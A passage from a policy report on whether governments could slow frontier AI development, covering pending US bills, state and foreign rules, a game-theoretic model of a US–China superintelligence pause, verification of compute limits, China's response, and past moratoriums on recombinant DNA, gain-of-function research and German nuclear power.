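Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so sponsors must reintroduce them. If all Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they will need two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. The prospects in the table are judgements based on those numbers and on who supports each measure.

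| Measure | Would it slow frontier development? | Prospects while Trump is president |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, with an immediate pause and a permanent ban on some systems | Very poor |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Representative Ro Khanna | Yes, by prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Very poor |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the commerce secretary issued an emergency order | Fair, if the parties settle the dispute over state laws |
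| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Slightly, by delaying some releases | Uncertain; it has waited for more than a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, except after a catastrophic incident | Fair |
| White House accord | No, unless companies choose to | Already signed, but voluntary |

Even some people who take the risk of extinction seriously doubt that Congress will order a pause. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a bill to research AI threats. When his office announced the bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, it cited the failed six-month pause and called any future pause unlikely.

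Democrats also disagree among themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda from the first day, while Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, has pointed to Trahan's work. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority. Without the panel, AI bills would have to get through more committees.

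Still, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus since September. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that public engagement and state laws had made her more optimistic about federal rules, and that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. A deal on audits or incident reports seems much more likely than one on slowing development.

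Sponsors could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the yearly defence bill. Leaders of both parties already support using that bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so Congress is closer to slowing AI development there than in America.

### States, the European Union and Britain

States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. So far, the best-known state laws on frontier AI regulate companies without limiting how fast they develop it. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres, which slows construction but does not limit what companies may train in existing ones.

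The European Union's AI Act uses the same number as the Sanders and Casar bill, 10^25 operations, but for a very different purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than this poses systemic risk. The developer can continue training but must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, but this gives it little power over research in California.

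Britain relies mainly on companies' cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but depends on companies for access and cannot block a release. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Even if Parliament passed them, Britain would face the same difficulty as the EU, because most of the companies it would want to slow down train their models in the United States.

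## Would rival countries slow down together?

Rival countries probably would not slow down together yet. The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does. A joint slowdown could in principle serve both countries' own interests, but only if each feared an AI catastrophe enough and was confident enough that the other was keeping to the deal.

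### If China did not slow down

The hardest objection to answer in American politics is that China would overtake the United States if Americans slowed down. President Trump raised it the day after Amodei published his September essay. He said the US was leading and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

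The best evidence for the objection is that Chinese AI companies are already close to their American rivals. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Alibaba has also announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

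Others, including Alberto Romero, think China is further behind. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a country can have fewer chips and still release models that do well on tests.

Rival countries may slow down together partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, some Chinese progress depends on American progress, and China would slow down somewhat if the US did.

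How long the US could slow down alone depends on the size of its lead and on how much it slows. Suppose the US is nine months ahead, both countries are advancing at the same speed, and China doesn't slow down. If the US stopped completely, China would catch up in nine months. If the US slowed by a quarter, China would gain one week in every four and need three years to catch up. With a three-month lead, the same slowdown could last a year before China caught up. The objection that China would catch up is therefore much weaker against a partial slowdown than against a full pause.

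Amodei wants to lengthen the lead. He favours continued limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, a crackdown on distillation, and better protection against model theft. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. These measures make China less likely to trust an American proposal to slow down together.

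### A game between two countries

A different reply is that nobody should want to win a race that might end in catastrophe for both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this argument to examine when two selfish countries would both choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

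In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once, either to race or to pause. The payoffs work as follows.

- A country that wins safely gets 1.
- A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0.
- If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −C. C can be greater than 1, because a catastrophe could be far worse than coming second.

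A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses has none. But racing makes winning more likely. If two equal countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% when the technical route to superintelligence is fairly certain.

Suppose W is 1. When both countries pause, each can expect 0.5, because it has an even chance of winning safely. A country that cheats and races alone can expect

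0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. Above that level, cheating on a mutual pause doesn't pay, even if nobody would notice. When the rival is already racing, though, pausing is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, the best choice depends on the rival. The table shows what a country can expect if C is 4.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
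|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **Country races** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

If both countries are pausing, neither wants to start racing, and if both are racing, neither wants to be the first to stop. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma that companies face, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. For countries, that is true only when C is below 1.6.

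A C of 4 means that catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, with both compared to a safe loss. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everybody might put C far above 8.9, while someone who thinks a lost race would mean permanent domination by a hostile power, but a loss of control could be repaired, might put it below 1.6. So two leaders could agree that the risk is 15% and still disagree about whether to race.

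### What would change the answer

The levels of C at which countries would pause vary considerably with the assumptions. The next table shows the levels that result from putting different values into the paper's equations.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
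| Twice as much technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk, not 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| A frontrunner with a 75% chance of winning | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| A laggard with a 25% chance of winning | 2.9 | 13.8 |

The last two rows show a problem for Amodei's strategy. A larger American lead would make it easier for the US to pause, but China, as the laggard, would need to fear catastrophe more before it joined. If the frontrunner's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would pause once C reached about 1, even if its rival kept racing, while the laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.7. W partly reflects hostility between the countries, so chip controls could also make a joint pause harder if China sees them as an attempt to contain it.

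Amodei could reply that real countries bargain. The US could offer to sell China more chips in return for limits on development, and a wider gap would make that offer more valuable. The model leaves out such deals, so it can't show whether pressure would lead China to negotiate.

This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a loss of control would hurt both countries equally and could be worse than defeat. A government that doubts this would see superintelligence as an ordinary weapon, dangerous mainly in enemy hands, and would have little reason to pause. The second is that a pause removes the whole risk and that somebody still builds superintelligence safely afterwards. If safety researchers used the time badly, a mutual pause would be worth less than 0.5 and cheating would become more tempting. A permanent ban would also be worth less, because nobody would receive the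 benefits of superintelligence.

Other simplifications affect the basic result less but matter a lot politically. Roussel and colleagues let each country choose only once, although real governments could watch each other and respond. They also leave out pacing, a middle option between racing and pausing. They treat each country as a single actor, although they acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest.

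The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Its evidence includes the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI and the safety institutes that several governments have created. But the outcome in the model depends on how the leaders of the two countries see the danger. Trump's C seems low, since in November 2026 he described the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

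### Limits that outsiders can check

A country that would honour a joint pause may still race because it doubts its rival would honour it too. If the two countries are equal and C is 4, pausing is the better choice for a country that is at least 31% sure the other will pause. If C is 2, it has to be at least 79% sure. Less frightened governments therefore need much better ways to check that the other side is complying.

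Verification also matters for support at home. A member of Congress who votes for a limit has to answer the charge that only Americans will obey it. A promise from Beijing won't persuade many voters, but regular inspection reports might. They might reassure voters like the conservative men in the focus groups who worried that nothing would bind China, and they would make it harder for an opponent to accuse China of cheating without evidence.

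Companies face the same problem. Experts told Fortune that companies want the government to be able to confirm that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some of the experts suggested an international agreement similar to those on nuclear arms control.

Chips are probably the easiest thing to track. The blog Continuations points out that advanced AI chips pass through supply chains with only a few chokepoints, so inspectors could track them much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. A country could declare how many chips it has and where they are, and inspectors could compare its figures with the manufacturers' sales. Smuggled chips and undeclared chips made at home would make these counts less accurate.

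Inspectors could also visit data centres. The blog suggests a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors routinely visit declared nuclear sites and can demand access at short notice when they are suspicious. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. But a visit would reveal little about what the chips were doing, and governments would resist visits to military sites.

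Large training runs are harder to check than buildings, but they still leave traces. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a month to complete a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act and in the Sanders and Casar bill. With 1,000 chips, the run would take more than nine months, giving inspectors several chances to find it. If better methods later cut the number of operations needed tenfold, 1,000 chips could finish in about a month. A limit that inspectors can enforce today could therefore become much harder to enforce within a few years.

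Research inside a company is the hardest to check, and it is what Amodei most wants to slow. The chips that serve customers can also run AI agents that design the next model, and a new training method may exist only as a few files. Checking such research would require something like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed. American companies may accept evaluators from METR, but it is hard to imagine either government admitting the other's evaluators, who would learn trade and military secrets. A neutral body might be more acceptable, though it would have access to the same secrets.

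Published models create a further problem, because once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no inspector can recall them. China promotes open models abroad. On the weekend that Amodei's essay appeared, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Outsiders can test what China's open models can do, but those tests don't cover stronger systems that a company keeps to itself.

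Verification could be imperfect as long as it caught a violation before the cheating country gained a lead that the other couldn't close. Catching violations in time is easier for a ban on very large training runs than for a limit on how much AI may help with AI research, so the slowdown that is easiest for countries to verify may not be the one Amodei wants.

### How China answered Amodei

The Chinese government criticised Amodei's approach but did not dismiss the danger. When Reuters asked about the American calls for a slowdown, the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and did not mention slowing down (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*).

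Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate. In a fuller reply, published with *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, Guo called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control. He pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

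Other Chinese officials have voiced similar concerns. The minister of state security has called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI risks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the national standards agency and the internet regulator acknowledge that AI may go beyond human control. These statements undermine the claim that Beijing doesn't care about safety, but it could still race, since Guo also said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security.

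State newspapers were more hostile. Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that would choke off China first and offer it conditional negotiations later. A few days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. China Daily compared the proposed coordination among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

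The state controls these newspapers, but their editorials are not government policy, and they differ in their positions. China Daily also urged the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and called the planned talks on AI safety an opportunity. The complaint about containment has some basis, because Amodei wants to hold back Chinese AI. But he also wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, and the lowest levels of cooperation he proposed, such as a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, would not require China to give up its ambitions.

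### The US–China dialogue

The US-China talks on AI began before Amodei's essay. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a separate channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

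*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes the two governments' differing statements about their agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating about the far more powerful systems that campaigners want to ban. Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on development.

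On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could lay the groundwork for a later slowdown, because two countries can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability unless they measure it the same way.

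Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's less specific account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quotes Xi as telling Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". A rule about military decisions could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but companies could follow it and still develop frontier models at full speed.

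Trump ruled out anything stronger that same day. He told the leaders of other Pacific economies, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). For now, an American politician who opposes a slowdown can't blame China alone for the lack of a joint one, because the US president has rejected international limits.

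Chips remain a source of friction. Bessent said the US would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told The Straits Times that the two sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

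## Which past moratoriums on science and industry lasted?

Germany's phase-out of nuclear power took 21 years, and the government completed it even though most Germans had come to oppose it by the end. The US government's pause on funding for some risky virus research lasted just over three years, about three times as long as planned. The best-known moratorium in science, on certain genetic engineering experiments, lasted seven months, but the rules that replaced it restricted scientists for several more years.

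### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one species, join it to DNA from another and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop her because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

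Other scientists soon showed how easy the technique was. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signers asked only for caution in work with other animal DNA.

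The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly how long the wait would be. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They had several reasons to comply. The request was narrow and came from leaders of their field, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had made the technique work. Most of the research depended on public money, and no company yet sold anything made with the technique.

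The moratorium mainly hurt researchers, some more than others. Mertz moved to England to work on something else and never received legal recognition as an inventor of the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's work in November 1974, while both men were publicly asking others to hold back. The moratorium covered experiments but not patents, so it did nothing to stop the commercial race that followed.

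### How the pause became graded rules

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of precaution. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats, a ban on eating in the room and prompt disinfection, while the highest required airlocks and a shower on the way out.

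For riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, as a second barrier. They continued to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and expected to adjust it as they learned more.

The organisers made agreement easier by limiting the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the conference, excluded genetic engineering of humans and military uses from the discussion. The organisers also decided not to invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research. Critics of genetic engineering later raised those subjects in city councils, Congress and the courts.

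The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of laboratory security with three levels of weakened bacteria. At the middle level, on average only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, later wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he issued them without waiting for an environmental review because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". Voluntary restraint had lasted through a seven-month moratorium but was weakening 16 months after the conference.

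NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA research had some force because the agency could withdraw a scientist's funding. They did not bind privately funded work, although most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

The race to make human insulin tested this arrangement. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, apparently by mistake, used bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, his colleagues kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. Genentech, a new company, legally avoided the guidelines' strict rules for natural human DNA by building an artificial insulin gene, which Yi thinks helped it win the race.

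### Why scientists and officials relaxed the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who thought the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, so they hardly changed for two and a half years.

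The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced precautions for others and set out how to make further changes. Anyone proposing a change had to publish it at least 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it in public. The government also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists. In 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for much of the work with the laboratory strain, which about 80% of studies used. It exempted such work altogether in July 1981.

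By then some of the people who had called for the moratorium wanted to loosen the guidelines further. In 1981 Baltimore and a colleague proposed making them a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee voted 17 to 3 for a smaller change that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

Scientific evidence was one reason for the change. The experiments had caused no known harm, even after NIH relaxed the precautions, which is stronger evidence of safety than a lack of harm under strict containment. But Yi also points to growing political support for deregulation and private ownership of genetic engineering. Many of the scientists who judged the risk stood to gain from looser rules, so their reassuring conclusions deserved extra scrutiny. Those conclusions have held up well. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant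 DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research produced no new epidemic.

Congress never turned the guidelines into law. Members introduced at least 12 bills, some of which would have halted all the research pending a risk assessment. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and legislators lost interest during 1977 and 1978. Without a law, NIH could relax the rules as evidence came in, but it could also have relaxed them if the evidence had been poor.

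LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, estimates in his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson that the whole episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. Amodei hopes for a delay of roughly the same length in AI. Scientists accepted the delay in their research partly because most of their work could continue.

### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council imposed its own moratorium. Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA, and in June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story headlined "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing that filled City Hall.

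At a second hearing in July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, but only on experiments that required either of the two highest levels of laboratory security. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by a group of radical scientists, objected that supposedly safer work could continue with almost no physical barriers. The group wanted a national moratorium until there were democratic procedures for deciding on the research, a new risk assessment, and safer alternatives.

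The council also created a review board of local residents. The city manager chose people with no experience of biology research, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nurse who was also a nun. He decided against appointing people from both sides because he expected them to form hostile camps, according to his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). The board heard 75 hours of testimony, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports, and deliberated for another 25. Meanwhile, Harvard and MIT scientists set up stalls in the street and invited council representatives into their laboratories.

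The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's. In February 1977, seven months after the first vote, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and unanimously adopted the board's terms. Vellucci voted for the terms but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists on opposite sides of the debate praised the board's work.

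The vote shows that a narrow majority for a pause can become unanimous support for rules, though the citizens' board's part in this is less clear. The scientists' campaign may have changed minds, and a city of about 100,000 people had little power over research elsewhere. Councillor Barbara Ackerman warned that scientists who couldn't use their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

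### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or another organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Some of these experiments make a virus more deadly or contagious, to learn whether this could happen in nature. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers had already agreed to a voluntary moratorium, which they first planned for 60 days but kept for about a year.

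The US government's pause began on 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, including one that summer in which workers may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. Scientists who thought the experiments too dangerous had been pressing for restrictions, and one of them, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called the pause "really excellent news". Many others were surprised and unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

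The U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It halted existing work under contract but only asked scientists with grants to stop. The U.S. Government (2014) told researchers that tests on natural viruses, most flu surveillance and computer modelling could continue. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

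NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The number later rose to 21, and NIH allowed about half of them to resume during the pause. The pause never covered privately funded research. It therefore hurt a small group of virologists and whoever might have benefited from their work, and most Americans had no reason to notice it.

The pause was to end once the government adopted a new funding policy. Officials expected this to take 12 months, but it took 38. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department introduced a review panel to weigh the risks and benefits of proposals before NIH funded them. The review covered more kinds of organism than the pause had, but only projects that officials referred to the panel, and they referred very few.

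The debate over gain-of-function research returned after the Covid-19 pandemic. By 2023, polls found that most Americans thought the virus had probably come from a laboratory in China. Scientists still dispute this, but the belief gave the public a reason to care about a subject that few people had heard of in 2014. Republicans in Congress made it a major issue.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader review policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his administration wrote a replacement. The order also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. NIH then suspended dozens of studies. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy.

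The government set both pauses to end when officials wrote a policy, and both times the policy was late. A pause with this condition can last much longer than anyone intended, especially when few voters are waiting for the result. Support for a restriction can also move between political camps. The Obama administration began the first pause on the advice of worried scientists, and Trump began the second after a pandemic that many of his supporters blamed on such research.

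### Germany leaves nuclear power

Germany's anti-nuclear movement began protesting in the 1970s, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster greatly strengthened it. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, a party with roots in that movement. The coalition negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000, when nuclear plants generated about 30% of Germany's electricity, and put it into law in April 2002.

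The law banned new commercial reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce. The allowances totaled about 2,600 terawatt-hours, based on a working life of roughly 32 years per reactor. Companies could usually transfer an allowance from an older reactor to a newer one. They accepted the deal partly because it let them earn back their investment and included a promise not to disrupt plants still running.

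A weakness of the allowances was that a reactor could stay open longer if it produced less electricity. Critics accused the companies of running some old reactors at low output to keep them open until a friendlier government took office. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, who wanted to keep the reactors running longer, won the 2009 election.

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved extending the operating lives of nuclear plants by an average of 12 years in October 2010. Most Germans opposed the extension in polls that year, and tens of thousands of people protested in Berlin. In 2008, when oil was very expensive, Germans had been much more evenly divided in polls over whether to keep to the phase-out.

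The extension lasted only a few months. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension three days later, and the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that week, just over half of Germans wanted every reactor closed as soon as possible. Two weeks later the Greens won control of the state of Baden-Württemberg, which the Christian Democrats had governed for almost 58 years.

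In June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by the end of 2022. The seven reactors never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already out of service. The other nine received fixed closing dates, so companies could no longer delay closure by running them slowly. The Fukushima accident had changed the politics, but engineers had learned little from it about German reactors, which face no comparable risk from tsunamis. Merkel's explanation was that the accident had changed her view of risks that experts had called negligible.

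The reversals were expensive. Germany's constitutional court largely upheld the 2011 law but ruled that companies deserved compensation for some of their losses, including investments they had made because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and that most of the resulting social cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

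### Support during the energy crisis

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries, wholesale electricity in Germany cost more than twice as much on average as the year before. Three reactors remained, supplying about 6% of the country's electricity, and all were due to close in December. In August an ARD poll asked Germans what should happen to them:

| Preference | Share |
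|---|---|
| Close them at the end of 2022, as planned | 15% |
| Keep them running for a few more months | 41% |
| Use nuclear power for longer | 41% |

More than eight in ten therefore wanted the reactors to run past the deadline, but only half of those people wanted to keep nuclear power in the long term. Within the government, the Free Democrats wanted a longer extension, while the Greens would accept only a short one. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering all three reactors to run until 15 April 2023, and they closed on that date.

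By then 59% of Germans thought leaving nuclear power was wrong and 34% thought it was right, according to an ARD poll that month. A small majority had supported the decision in June 2011, and about half of people under 35 still supported the closure in 2023. Prices had fallen from their peak by April, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the opposition. People may also have worried about relying on imports or burning more coal.

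Germany's nuclear phase-out survived because closure had become the default. Opponents needed a new law to keep the reactors open, and the Greens could block one from inside the government. The companies had planned for closure for more than a decade and had not ordered fuel or trained staff to run the reactors for longer. The obstacles that make it hard for the US Congress to pass an AI slowdown could similarly protect one once it became law. But a phase-out that leads to dismantled plants is much harder to reverse than a pause in research. After winning the 2025 election, even the Christian Democrats, who had opposed the final closures, formed a government without a plan to restart the reactors.

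### The cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | German nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for it | Leading scientists in the field | Worried scientists, then the White House | Anti-nuclear movement and the Greens, later almost all parties |
| What stopped | Two types of experiment | Federal funding for some work on three kinds of virus | New reactors at once, existing ones in stages |
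| Who paid | Researchers, especially junior ones | A small group of virologists | Companies, taxpayers, electricity customers and people exposed to coal pollution |
| What would end it | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | A new funding policy | Nothing, since it was permanent |
| Length | Seven months, about as planned | 38 months, instead of 12 | 21 years, close to the original plan |
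| How support changed | Scientists grew impatient as evidence of safety accumulated | Little public interest until the pandemic, then strong Republican support | Majority support in 2011, majority opposition by 2023 |
| What followed | Graded rules, which NIH relaxed from 1979 | Case-by-case review, then another suspension in 2025 | Permanent closure |

Public support explains little about how long these restrictions lasted. The first gain-of-function pause lasted three years with hardly any public attention, and the German nuclear phase-out continued after it lost majority support. Support mattered most when governments had to make a new decision, as in Cambridge in 1976 or Germany in 2011. Both decisions came within weeks of alarming news, but the Cambridge council then had a board examine the danger before making a permanent decision.

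The cases also differ in what people learned while they waited. Scientists could test weakened bacteria in a laboratory and found the danger smaller than they had feared. Nuclear engineers had decades of operating records, but Germans still disagreed about how to weigh a very rare disaster. AI researchers might find reassuring, alarming or inconclusive evidence during a slowdown. A moratorium that ended well because the danger proved small is a poor guide to the last two outcomes.

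### Why famous moratoriums can mislead

Historians write about moratoriums that were adopted, and mostly about the dramatic ones. Suppose campaigners call for 50 moratoriums, governments or scientists adopt ten, and five of those last as long as intended. A historian who studies only the ten would find that half succeeded, although only one in ten of the original calls led to a moratorium that lasted. The six-month AI pause proposed in 2023 would be left out of such a history because it was never adopted.

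This selection can also make moratoriums look worse than they are, because failures such as America's prohibition of alcohol are famous, while restrictions that work attract little attention. Few people have heard of the ban on mining in Antarctica, for example, which has been in force since 1998. Different examples could therefore support almost any conclusion about whether moratoriums last. The same caution applies to past attempts at delay in war and the arms race.

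The biggest difference between these cases and frontier AI is the money at stake. Genentech did not exist when scientists paused their experiments in 1974, and its insulin project began in 1976 with an investment of $100,000, according to Yi. Anthropic's $450 billion of cloud contracts are worth several hundred thousand times as much, even after inflation. The gain-of-function pause affected about two dozen publicly funded projects.

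German electricity companies, which had far more to lose, are the closest comparison to AI companies. But their reactors were already built, and the 2002 law let them keep earning money for up to two decades. AI companies have yet to spend most of what they have promised, and they need revenue from future models to pay for it. None of these moratoriums stopped work to which companies had committed comparable sums.

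## What happened to past policies of delay in war and the arms race?

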